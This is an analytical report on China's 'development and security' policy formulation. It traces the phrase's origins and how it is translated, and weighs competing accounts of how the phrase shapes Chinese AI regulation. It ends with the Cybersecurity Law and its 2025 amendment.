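# China's "development and security" formulation and the priority given to frontier AI safety

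## What a Chinese policy formulation is, and how "development and security" became one

"Development and security" (发展和安全) is a pair of goals in Chinese technology law and policy. The ruling Chinese Communist Party uses the phrase to tell officials to plan for economic growth and protection against danger together. The most common wording, 统筹发展和安全, means "coordinate development and security". A more specific wording, 发展和安全并重, calls for "equal emphasis" on the two. Versions of the phrase appear in statutes on cybersecurity and data and in rules on artificial intelligence, and Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary since 2012, repeats it in speeches.

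Analysts disagree about whether the phrase signals strict regulation, leaves room for action on the most serious AI risks, or mainly makes industrial promotion sound respectable. Choosing between these readings requires knowing something about what kind of phrase it is, because the party does not treat it as ordinary prose.

### How a formulation works

A policy formulation, or *tifa* (提法), is a fixed phrase that the party leadership issues to state a political judgement or policy line, and that officials then repeat word for word. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Howard Wang, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, traces such phrases from private argument to public slogan. Leaders and their advisers argue in the *neibu* (内部, "internal") system of restricted documents and newsletters, where dissent is comparatively safe.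 Once they agree, the propaganda apparatus publishes the result in open channels such as the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper.

For the party, choosing the wording is part of making a decision. A group that party leaders formed in 1986 to plan political reform agreed on the substance first, then spent two days debating which phrase should sum it up. Small changes in wording can signal large changes in policy. Until 2013 the party's line was that markets played a "fundamental" role in allocating resources. That year the leadership changed the adjective to "decisive" to make clear that it would not tolerate excessive state interference. In 1953 the Central Committee, the party's governing body between congresses, wrote to every party committee, ministry and newspaper to withdraw one slogan about Soviet technology and prescribe another.

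Officials respond to a new formulation with *biaotai* (表态, "declaring one's position"), repeating the phrase in their own speeches and articles to show loyalty to the leader who issued it. Officials who disagree almost never say so, but they can leave the phrase out or keep using an older one. When a leader introduces a phrase and colleagues don't repeat it, Wang takes this as evidence that they are probably still arguing.

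Repetition of the phrase is weaker evidence. A local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that a work report with no mention of the tasks set from above "is not a good report", however much work it describes. Writers in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the party's central training school, have complained for years about cadres who declare their position and then do nothing. Action does sometimes follow. In a survey of Chinese officials' statements on security that spring, Lau (2025) found the party secretary of Jiangxi province describing a system that made security part of cadres' performance reviews. But a ministry or company that quotes the phrase in a document on AI shows only that it knows the current party line.

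Plenty of Chinese slogans are not formulations. Wang looks for four marks:

- The phrase carries a political judgement, and party media repeat it verbatim. The party regards its wording as scientifically exact, so that a paraphrase would change the judgement.
- It comes down a clear line of authority from party leaders or institutions. A popular slogan with no such origin does not count.
- The party distributes it to its own organs, which study it in compulsory sessions. Its weight depends on its place in major documents.
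- It names or resolves what Marxists call a contradiction, a conflict between two things the party wants or must deal with.

The development-and-security formulation has all four, and the last explains much about it. The verb 统筹 is short for a longer expression meaning to plan as a unified whole. Wang thinks "coordinate" is too weak a translation because it suggests two separate things getting along, and prefers "integrated approach". An official who uses the phrase is therefore saying that development and security are a single task, but the phrase gives no rule for when they conflict.

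Wang acknowledges that the method can show what the party tells itself it is doing, and sometimes why, but is rarely enough to predict what leaders will do next. He says interpretation errors are common and that he has made them himself. He cites a Bloomberg story from days before the 2022 party congress whose headline said Xi might drop the "development first" slogan, which Xi ended up keeping.

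### From "development first" to equal emphasis

The older slogan goes back at least to 1992, when Deng Xiaoping, the leader who had opened the economy to markets, declared on a tour of southern China that "development is the hard truth" (发展才是硬道理). Ten years later Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, tied growth to the party's survival by saying that development must be its "first priority" (第一要务) in governing the country. Every party congress report since then has included some version of this development-first language.

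Xi began to test alternatives in 2014. On 15 April he addressed the first meeting of a new national security commission. In the official English text, Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), he called national security the party's "top priority" and extended it to eleven fields, from territory and the armed forces to culture, science and technology, and ecology. He added that development was the foundation of security, and security a precondition for development. He used the equal-emphasis version in May at a summit on Asian security in Shanghai, in a speech the foreign ministry published in English as *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation* (2014). An early form of the coordinating version came in November at a conference on foreign affairs. All three audiences were there to discuss security or diplomacy, and none was in charge of the economy.

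The economic planners did not take up the new language. When the Central Committee met in October 2015 to prepare the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, its communiqué kept development first and mentioned security without ranking it or using Xi's trial phrases. The plan itself also kept development as the "first priority". According to the introduction to the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought*, an American translation of a party essay from 2020, the phrases survived in security documents and in the national security section of the 2017 congress report, while Xi himself returned to growth-centred slogans in several major speeches.

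Wang reads the gap as quiet resistance among senior leaders. The Center reaches a similar view, but its editors say they rely heavily on an earlier article of his, so the two amount to one argument. The argument is plausible, but nobody outside the party has seen the internal debate, and Xi's own returns to the old slogan could also mean that he was in no hurry. Wang concedes that the gap became visible only in hindsight, so an analyst in 2014 could not have known that Xi's proposal had stalled.

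Wang's best evidence comes from a database of Chinese newspapers, in which he found two references to the coordinating version from 2002 to 2016. There were 47 in 2017, 54 in 2018 and 40 in 2019, then 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. This is *biaotai* on a large scale, and the timing points to a decision from the top in 2020. The counts don't fit well with the Center's suggestion that adoption quickened from 2018 onwards, since they jumped in 2017 and then stayed roughly level until 2020. They are raw totals for one wording, so they miss trial phrases that Xi worded differently.

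Wang warns against counting words within a single document, a practice *Study Times* objected to as early as 2012. After the 2022 party congress, many analysts writing in English pointed out that the word for security appeared 91 times in Xi's report, up from 54 in the 2017 report, and some concluded that security had gained importance relative to other policies. A count across newspapers measures how many officials are following the party line, but a count within one text does not. A phrase's importance depends on whether it appears in the parts of a document that set the party's doctrine, and on who approved that document. The same caution applies to an AI law or plan that uses "security" often.

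On 29 October 2020 the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the five-year plan covering 2021 to 2025. These placed the coordinating version among the plan's guiding principles for the first time and gave the subject its own chapter. On 11 December Xi lectured the Politburo, the party's top leadership body of some two dozen people, on national security and set out ten requirements. In the fourth he joined the two versions by saying that the party must coordinate development and security and give them equal emphasis. Officials were to take more account of security when pursuing growth and to aim for a "dynamic balance". In the official translation, Xi's *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (2023), the fifth requirement ranks political security, meaning the safety of the state's power and political system, above other kinds of security.

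To explain the timing in 2020, the Center points to Xi's growing power to appoint his own people and to a run of bad news that may have shaken officials' faith in trade and investment: slower growth, troubled projects abroad and a trade war with the United States. The pandemic probably contributed too. Pekingnology (2020), a newsletter on Chinese politics, noted that Yuan Peng, the think-tank president who briefed the Politburo that December, had argued earlier in the year that Covid-19 showed how security failures could wipe out economic gains overnight. Yuan wrote that Deng's hard truth now needed a qualifier, since only secure development counted as a hard truth.

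This left the party with two rankings of development and security. Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, tried to reconcile them in an essay in the *People's Daily* on 31 December 2020, which the Center translated. He reaffirmed that development was the party's top priority but said that neither goal could come at the other's expense, likening them to the two wheels of a cart. The Center's editors find this self-serving, since the decision gave Chen's own security bureaucracy a place in economic planning. They have a point, but Chen also had to affirm both phrases, as any official must when two authorised phrases seem to clash.

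Xi affirmed both as well. His report to the party congress of October 2022 again called development the party's "first priority", but dropped Jiang's "must". Party writers have since settled on calling development the "first priority" (第一要务) and national security the "top priority" (头等大事). English usage blurs even that difference. The Business Standard report *Xi Jinping sticks to economic goals, calling development top priority* uses "top priority" for development, while the official translation of Xi's April 2014 speech uses it for national security.

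| Occasion | Chinese wording | English rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang, 2002 | 必须把发展作为党执政兴国的第一要务 | development must be the party's first (or top) priority |
| Xi, April 2014 | 发展是安全的基础，安全是发展的条件 | development is the foundation of security, security the precondition for development |
| Xi, May 2014 | 发展和安全并重 | "focus on both development and security" |
| Xi, November 2014 | 统筹发展安全两件大事 | pursue development and security priorities "in a balanced way" |
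| Central Committee, October 2020 | 统筹发展和安全 | coordinate, or take an integrated approach to, development and security |
| Xi, December 2020 | 坚持统筹发展和安全，坚持发展和安全并重 | consider the two "of equal importance" |
| Xi, October 2022 | 发展是党执政兴国的第一要务 | development is the party's first (or top) priority |

The November 2014 English wording comes from a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and readers would be unlikely to recognize in it an earlier form of the phrase in the 2020 row.

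The formulation has since gained standing. In February 2025 Xi told the Politburo that development is a hard truth and "security is also a hard truth", according to CSIS's translation of the official readout. This extended Deng's old slogan about development to security. A later party essay, translated by the newsletter Sinocism as *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, says the Central Committee has made coordinating development and security one of the principles that economic and social development must follow in the 2026–2030 plan period.

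### One word for "safety" and "security"

English speakers who work on AI usually separate safety, which concerns accidents and harmful behaviour by a system, from security, which concerns attackers and threats to the state. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全), so translators have to choose, and sometimes use both English words in one text. The official English version of a speech Xi gave in February 2017 uses "security" for the nation and cyberspace, and "safety" for transport, hazardous chemicals and big data. The title of the national standard for generative AI services contains *anquan* twice, and the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, uses a different English word each time. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* has a subtitle that begins "Cybersecurity Technology – Basic Safety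 Requirements".

Translating *anquan* as either "security" or "safety" can mislead. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's "AI Security White Paper" uses "security issues" in a passage that runs from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English writers would call safety. "Safety" can make a text on political control sound like a text on accidents. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes generative AI standards that require developers to guard against 31 risks. Some are familiar abroad, but the list starts with violations of the party's "core socialist values", including threats to national unity. Developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and refresh it monthly. The sample test questions classify Uyghur cultural exchange programmes as a danger to national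 unity, and when the Project's researcher asked three Chinese chatbots about these programmes, two replied only with praise of government policy.

Analysts disagree about how broadly to read the word. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge whose English version refers to "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, saw in it a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project replied that ten of the signatories had also helped to draft the standards, so they probably understood the pledge as a party-led project that puts political security first. That shows the companies knew the political meaning of *anquan*, but they could also have had other meanings in mind, since a developer can both censor answers about Taiwan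 and test whether its models help with bioweapons. The word alone doesn't settle which meaning applies, so readers have to look at the harms that a text names.

### What frontier AI safety means

Frontier AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. The harms usually considered are a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The definition excludes censorship of chatbots and most rules on privacy, fraud and the labelling of AI-generated content.

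The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in the dangers of frontier AI to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, whose concerns later drew in senior policy figures such as Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The development-and-security formulation came instead from a doctrine of national security with political security at its core. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", officials can bring frontier risks under the existing phrase without seeking approval for a new one. They can also satisfy the security half of the phrase entirely through content control, or by protecting the supply of chips, without addressing frontier risks.

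### Which documents bind whom

The formulation appears in documents that differ widely in force. The texts with the most political authority are those that party leaders approve collectively, chiefly congress reports, Central Committee decisions and communiqués, and the party's recommendations for five-year plans. Drafting a congress report takes about a year and draws several thousand suggested revisions. These texts direct officials and party members, and lower-ranking documents must conform to them, but a company cannot be fined for violating one.

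The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its standing committee passes laws, which rank above the administrative regulations of the State Council, the cabinet. Those regulations rank above the rules of ministries and agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for AI, as well as for the internet and data. Laws, regulations and rules can all impose duties on companies, though ministries have much less freedom than legislators to set penalties. Government bodies also issue plans, opinions and notices, which guide officials and direct public money but generally create no new offences.

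The party's wording is routinely passed down this ladder. Wang describes procedures for checking that regulatory and policy documents agree with party decisions, and staff at the legislature check that drafts reproduce formulations exactly. The phrase usually appears in a principle clause, an article that states aims or attitudes and creates no specific duty or penalty. Its inclusion there is therefore close to automatic, so readers can infer little from it about a rule's strictness, meaning how demanding the rule is in its duties, approvals before launch, penalties and enforcement.

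Technical standards rank lowest. In AI, most come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance, and most are formally voluntary. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the tougher parts of the generative AI standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. But providers must complete a filing (备案), a registration with a safety assessment, before they offer certain AI services to the public, and China Media Project points out that the CAC applies its standards at that stage. A congress report that mentions security 91 times may never directly affect a developer, who may still have to hold back a product because it failed a question bank in a voluntary standard.

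## Four accounts of what the formulation does to regulation

Chinese drafters copy the development-and-security formulation into new rules almost automatically, so its presence is weak evidence of how strict a rule is. It could still influence how regulators treat companies. There are four main accounts of that influence, and much of the disagreement is about who controls the phrase's meaning. Some scholars hold that party leaders use it to give orders. Others think that ministries, companies and scholars interpret it to suit their own aims. More suspicious readers see it as cover for promoting industry. In the last account, the phrase matters little, and regulation tightens and loosens with economic growth, China's position against the United States in AI, and the party's wish for political control.

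### Orders to officials

Scholars of party language make the strongest case for treating the formulation as an instruction. The historian Michael Schoenhals, who studied the party's control of its vocabulary in *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), called this control "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state" (quoted in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*) and concluded that it mostly serves people who already hold power. Howard Wang, who applies this approach to the Xi era, treats formulations as policy directives to the bureaucracy.

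One of his examples shows that even a small deviation can matter. In 2019 Zhang Zhiming, a director at the Central Party School, argued in *Study Times* that it was wrong to say that the party had changed "from a revolutionary party to a ruling party". Jiang Zemin and his successor Hu Jintao had both used that shortened phrase. Zhang said that officials who used it broke party discipline. Holly Snape, who studies party documents, took this as a sign that the leadership had restricted debate on the subject and wanted the party to be revolutionary and governing at once.

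In October 2020, the party leadership placed security beside development in its economic plans. Schoenhals and Howard Wang were not writing about AI rules, but their approach clearly implies that rules on technology companies should then have become stricter and stayed strict until the leadership changed the wording again.

The second half of that prediction matters because Howard Wang holds both that altered wording means altered policy and that new policy decisions produce new formulations. If regulators ease off while the phrase stays the same, either the easing took place below the level at which the party issues formulations, or Wang's rule is too strong. His own historical account includes a long delay between policy and wording. The party declared "peace and development" the theme of the times in 1978, in place of Mao's "war and revolution", but no congress report adopted the phrase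 until 1987, when Deng's reforms were already well under way.

There is some evidence that the new wording reached officials as more than a slogan. In early 2022 the party sent its committees a 150-page manual on national security, with a chapter on coordinating development and security. The chapter, which the Center for Strategic Translation published in English as *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, tells officials that material living standards "are not everything". According to the Center, superiors used to judge local leaders by economic growth, but growth figures alone no longer suffice. Researchers disagree about how far growth ever decided promotions, though, so it is hard to know how much this changed officials' incentives.

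### A phrase for others to fill

Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist at Lancaster University, argues that the people who receive a slogan do much more to shape its meaning. His *Slogan Politics* examines three of Xi's foreign policy concepts, among them the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and construction abroad. He found that each began as a vague idea with no blueprint. Leaders announced the name first and expected officials and academics to supply the content, a sequence he calls a "soft" opening. Leaders sometimes keep a concept vague on purpose so that more people can support it.

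Belt and Road started as a policy towards China's neighbours and grew into a global one. As it grew, powerful domestic actors used the name to justify almost any project they already wanted, and Beijing struggled to coordinate them. Zeng agrees with Howard Wang that officials repeat a leader's slogan to show loyalty. But he disagrees with the view that slogans are instruments of control, because he thinks leaders do not fully control their own concepts even inside China.

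According to the Center for Strategic Translation, officials, propagandists and state-affiliated scholars compete in a similar way to attach their priorities to any new term a senior leader introduces, and the ideas of those who succeed enter the official explanations. A term should therefore be easiest to reinterpret when it is new and harder once those explanations exist. The development-and-security formulation has had an official explanation, in the manual, since at least 2022. But the manual ties it to inequality, pollution, innovation and foreign trade, which leaves ministries plenty of room to attach their own priorities.

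On this view, the phrase should appear in both strict and lax rules, and a rule's strictness should depend on who drafts it. Chen Wenqing, the state security minister, called in his 2020 essay for security work in every sector of national development. An economic planner could quote the same phrase when asking a regulator to spare businesses.

Zeng's evidence comes from concepts aimed largely at foreign governments, whose reactions helped to shape them, but the development-and-security formulation is mainly for officials at home, who have more to lose by misreading it. His account is also hard to refute, since almost any mixture of rules would fit it. It would be weakened if rival ministries began to write equally strict rules after years of using the same phrase.

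### Cover for industrial promotion

The idea that security language disguises economic policy appears more often as a doubt than as a developed theory. The Center for Strategic Translation's introduction to the manual comes close to stating it, noting that the manual gives new reasons for old policies. Xi had earlier defended reducing inequality as a matter of fairness, while the manual defends it as protection against political polarisation and populism. Xi had praised technological innovation for fuelling the economy and cleaning the air, but in the manual it became a "matter of our survival".

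The editors could not tell whether leaders believed these arguments or had added them afterwards to push a reluctant bureaucracy into costly reforms. They found the security case for economic self-reliance more convincing, because foreign governments can cut off Chinese companies' access to technology.

Their doubt is about economic policy in general, and applying it to AI takes a further step. If officials decide that technological backwardness is the worst form of insecurity, then subsidising AI companies and sparing them from regulation both count as security work. Chinese writers have made a similar claim. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, report that the legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the 2023 generative AI rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", an expression they say is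 common in party circles. Someone who accepts this view can quote the formulation in full and still favour growth every time.

If the phrase is mainly cover, duties on companies should be weak wherever industry would have to pay for them. Events from 2020 to 2022 contradict this. The authorities fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, stopped the share offering of its financial affiliate Ant Group at the last minute, and destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry. Content rules also require AI developers to pay for testing and filtering. The account is therefore plausible only in a narrower form, in which officials spare industry except where the party's own control is at stake. Frontier AI safety is a good test of this version because the work is expensive for developers and brings the party no immediate political return.

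### Growth, capability and control

Singer and Sheehan explain Chinese AI policy largely without reference to its slogans. They argue that China's leaders loosen control and use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong. Economic conditions determine whether the economic harm from control seems acceptable. They use these two factors to divide the period since 2017 into four policy eras. The last column of the table adds the party's official wording in each period.

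| Era | Economy | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Lead agency | Regulation | Official wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Growth around 6.5% a year | Catching up | Ministry of Science and Technology | Minimal | Development first in economic plans; Xi's newer phrases in security documents |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Largely level with the United States | CAC | Heavy fines and investigations; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes | Coordinating version in economic plans from October 2020 |
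| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | CAC and National Development and Reform Commission | Softer final rules on generative AI; national AI law delayed | Coordinating version kept |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Weak | At the frontier, after DeepSeek-R1 | Unsettled | Labelling rules alongside a push for adoption | Coordinating version kept |

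In the Go-Go years, Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. Local governments competed to host the industry, and the CAC played only a small part. The party was beginning to worry that recommendation algorithms would weaken its hold on what people read. By 2020 many in the party thought that China had caught up, partly because its companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. The CAC took the lead, writing rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes, and opening a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi.

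ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence, just as the economy was faltering. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. The CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI were as strict as anything from the crackdown. Scholars held roundtables to criticise them, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final text that July was milder.

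The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, signed those rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and signature order is one measure of bureaucratic rank in China. The NDRC also gained from a procedure that requires officials to assess how new regulations would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. If, as Zeng expects, a rule reflects the interests of the bodies that write it, a stronger NDRC would explain the loosening equally well.

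Growth and technological confidence rose and fell together until 2025, so nobody can tell from this history which of them drove the changes in regulation. The dates also fit imperfectly, because the crackdown began in 2020, when growth was 2.3 per cent, while the loosening followed a year of 3.1 per cent growth. Leaders may well have treated the 2020 slump as temporary, but outsiders have to infer that belief from their policies. The strict draft of April 2023 came five months after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that agencies keep their habits for a while after conditions change.

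The Crossroads era is more informative because the two drivers no longer point in the same direction. Chinese models looked strong after DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, yet venture capital funding for the country's AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control that year, including mandatory labels on AI-generated content. Provincial officials reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of its staff reportedly surrendered their passports. At the same time, state-owned companies and local governments were rushing to adopt DeepSeek's models. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan declined to forecast which tendency would prevail.

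### The same words in the crackdown and the loosening

The coordinating version was official policy from October 2020, through most of the crackdown and all of the loosening. Regulation still differed sharply between the two periods (last two columns of the table). Because the formulation stayed the same, it can't by itself explain the difference between 2021 and 2023.

The timing of the formulation's arrival loosely fits the crackdown. Singer and Sheehan date the turn to early 2020, months before the Central Committee adopted the phrase, but the best-known penalties came afterwards. The loosening has no such match, since the party did not withdraw the phrase. The formulation might still explain what stayed the same. The CAC kept control of content policy throughout, and the filing system for generative AI grew out of an algorithm registry it had built during the crackdown.

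One reply is that the phrase did change, in ways that a one-line summary leaves out. The 2021 five-year plan added "more secure" to the official list of qualities for development, and the party wrote secure development into its constitution in 2022. Xi's congress report that October dropped the "must" from the development-first formulation. Officials may have noticed these changes and adjusted. How often they repeated the phrase could matter as well, but Howard Wang's newspaper count stops in 2021.

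This reply is worth testing, but it is easy to abuse. Analysts who know that rules loosened in 2023 can point out that Xi's 2022 report reaffirmed growth. If the rules had tightened, they could have pointed to the missing "must" instead. The claim is testable only if someone says in advance which change in wording should lead to which change in the rules. Documents with both a draft and a final version are useful for this, because the wording and the duties may change between them while the economy stays much the same.

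Even if the wording matched the rules, that would not show that the wording affected them, because the same leaders choose both. If party leaders grow worried about technology companies, they may adopt a sterner phrase and approve a sterner law within months of each other, without either causing the other. This possibility is supported by Howard Wang's own account of the process, in which party leaders settle the substance of a decision before they look for a phrase to sum it up. Finding an effect of the words themselves would require checking whether people who had no part in the decision, such as provincial officials or ministry staff, behaved differently after the phrase reached them.

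Leaders also benefit from keeping the wording unchanged. Howard Wang notes that the party likes its public documents to show foresight and continuity, and a phrase that covers both strictness and leniency lets it reverse course without admitting a mistake. The verb 统筹 ("coordinate") served a similar purpose during the pandemic. In March 2022, when lockdowns were doing the economy considerable harm, official media praised Xi for coordinating epidemic control with economic and social development.

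### Whose security

Another group of critics thinks the word *anquan* (安全) explains more than the balance between development and security. They read it mainly as protection of party rule when it appears in AI policy. China Media Project bases this reading on the tests regulators ask companies to run. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the generative AI standard helped to write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research and public art as possible vehicles for extremism. A model from Zhipu, a company that regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings, produced an answer denying that there was any democratisation process in Taiwan. China Media Project adds that some Western researchers count state manipulation of information among AI's catastrophic risks, so such a standard could increase one of the dangers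 it is supposed to manage.

Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) extends the criticism to China's diplomacy. She finds that Chinese proposals for global AI governance centre on development and security and offer little on individual rights such as freedom of expression. In July 2025 China and the other members of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, issued a statement calling for respect for linguistic and ethnic diversity. Later that year an Australian think tank reported that China was using language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance of their speakers.

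The critics have a strong case on content control, whose requirements every generative AI service must meet to win approval from Chinese regulators. They have shown less about other risks. Like the formulation, the party's wish for control was present during both the crackdown and the loosening, so it can explain which rules stayed strict but not why others became milder.

Singer and Sheehan suggest that the party may have reassessed the threat from chatbots. A chatbot's stray remark about Tiananmen in a private conversation does less political damage than a post that millions share. The CAC accepted filings for 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, which suggests that it had grown more confident that it could control what they produce.

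Chinese officials deny that security and development compete. Chen's essay, as translated by the Center for Strategic Translation, blames the fall of most Chinese dynasties on a failure to manage the two together, and concludes that combining them brings prosperity and conflict between them brings death. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University, applies the idea to AI in *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security* (2026). He says that every country now seeks this balance and that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework embodies it.

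Development and security often support each other. A company that can't protect its users' data will lose those users, and a poor country can't afford good regulators. But the two goals sometimes conflict, and China's leaders have had to choose between them. They sacrificed growth for control when they closed most of the tutoring industry, and accepted less control to help growth when they softened the draft rules on generative AI. Describing both decisions as a balance doesn't help a regulator make the next one.

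Wang Jisi, a prominent international relations scholar at Peking University, made a related objection in a 2022 speech. He warned that the endless pursuit of security could consume the wealth and freedom it is meant to protect. *Wang Jisi on The Relationship Between National Security and Other National Objectives* (2025) reproduces the argument. *Beijing's National Security Strategy After the 20th Communist Party Congress* (Cai, 2023) reports that he told a seminar in Singapore in April 2023 that sixteen types of security served the overall aim of keeping the party system stable. Development remained a priority, but security could now override it. *Ideological Security as National Security*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and describes a view of national security that covers nearly all policymaking, including economics. On that reading, development is no longer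 a separate goal to balance against security, and regulation should tighten steadily. The loosening of regulation after 2022 is evidence against this reading.

### Measuring strictness and attention to frontier risks

Comparing these accounts across cases requires two measures. The first is strictness, which can be higher or lower than a rule's wording suggests. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which is too vague to enforce, but they also pushed platforms to let users switch recommendations off. The April 2023 draft required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. The practical effect of an impossible duty depends on when the regulator chooses to enforce it.

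The second measure is attention to frontier risks. A document scores low if it mentions only *anquan* in general, higher if it names harms such as biological attacks or loss of control, higher still if it makes somebody responsible for preventing them, and highest if a regulator checks the work and can punish failure. The Central Committee's decision of July 2024 called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", a phrase that names no harm or responsible body. Some foreign observers took it as a commitment on frontier risks, but Singer and Sheehan found that months passed without clear signs of a government-linked institution to work on them.

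The two measures need separate scores because a rule can be strict and ignore frontier risks entirely, as the algorithm rules did. The accounts also differ about the second measure:

- If formulations work as orders, ministries should take up frontier risks after top leaders name them in an authoritative phrase, and seldom before.
- Zeng's approach suggests patchy attention, strongest where a scientist or an agency has found a way to attach the subject to *anquan*.
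- If the phrase is cover, official documents will mention frontier risks freely, because mentioning them costs nothing, and will impose few expensive duties.
- Singer and Sheehan's approach suggests that attention should grow as Chinese models approach the frontier. They thought they saw this beginning in early 2025, when Xi warned the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks.
- Critics who see *anquan* as protection of party rule would expect binding duties on frontier risks to lag well behind duties on political content.

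## The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and its 2025 amendment

China's Cybersecurity Law adopted the coordinating version of the formulation by amendment, so its text can be compared before and after. The legislature's standing committee passed the law on 7 November 2016 by 154 votes to none, with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's record of its passage, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The law came into force in June 2017. The standing committee first amended it on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amended Article 3 commits cybersecurity work to coordinating development and security. If the phrase makes rules stricter, the amended law should have heavier duties or penalties, and the drafting history should connect them to the phrase.

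### What the 2016 law required

The 2016 law already paired security with growth, in narrower terms. Article 1 lists "informatization" (信息化), the spread of digital technology through the economy and society, as one of the law's purposes. Article 3 commits the state to equal emphasis (并重) on cybersecurity and informatization, the same word used in the equal-emphasis version that Xi had tried out in 2014. Both articles state principles. The duties come later in the law and fall on "network operators", defined as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, which covers almost any company with a website or an app.

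Four sets of duties matter most. Article numbers here refer to the original 2016 text, which DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018) gives in English.

- **Graded protection (Article 21).** Operators place their networks on a scale of five levels, according to the harm a successful attack would do. They must name a person responsible for security, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that operators assess their own level and, depending on the result, file a report with the police.
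- **Critical infrastructure (Articles 31 to 38).** Operators of important systems in fields such as energy, finance and transport must also vet staff in key posts, hold emergency drills and test their security at least once a year.
- **Security review (Article 35).** When these operators buy network products that might affect national security, the purchase must pass a government review. An operator that skips the review pays between one and ten times the purchase price.
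- **Data localisation (Article 37).** The same operators must store personal information and "important data" in mainland China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad, a duty that later data laws developed further.

Article 47 adds a duty for all operators to delete content that Chinese law prohibits, keep a record of it and report it.

The 2016 law combined demanding duties with small fines, four years before the party put the coordinating version of the formulation into its economic plans. An ordinary company that neglected graded protection risked a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, and only if it refused to correct the fault or had already caused harm. The maximum for critical infrastructure was 1 million yuan.

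### What the amendment changed

CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the amended text in full. The main changes are these:

| Subject | 2016 article | New article | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership; coordinating version | none | 3 | New principle clause |
| Equal emphasis on cybersecurity and informatization | 3 | 4 | Kept |
| AI | none | 20 | New principle clause |
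| Graded protection | 21 | 23 | Same duties; maximum fine up from 100,000 to 10 million yuan |
| Certification of key network equipment | 23 | 25 | Same duty; sellers now face fines of up to five times their illegal gains |
| Critical infrastructure | 31–38 | 33–40 | Same duties; maximum fine for neglecting protection up from 1 million to 10 million yuan |
| Security review | 35 | 37 | Same duty and scale of fines; operators must also undo any effect on national security |
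| Data localisation | 37 | 39 | Same duty; other laws now set the penalty |
| Removal of prohibited content | 47 | 49 | Same duty; maximum fine up from 500,000 to 10 million yuan |
| Conduct abroad | 75 | 77 | Liability widened from attacks on critical infrastructure to any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity |

Ten of the fourteen items in the amending decision concern penalties or liability, and none of the fourteen adds a security duty for operators. The item that comes closest to doing so restates that operators handling personal information must obey the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, which already applied to them.

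The law's penalties did become stricter. *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that regulators can now fine a company for the violation itself, without waiting for it to cause damage or for the company to refuse to correct it. The first fine is still only 10,000 to 50,000 yuan.

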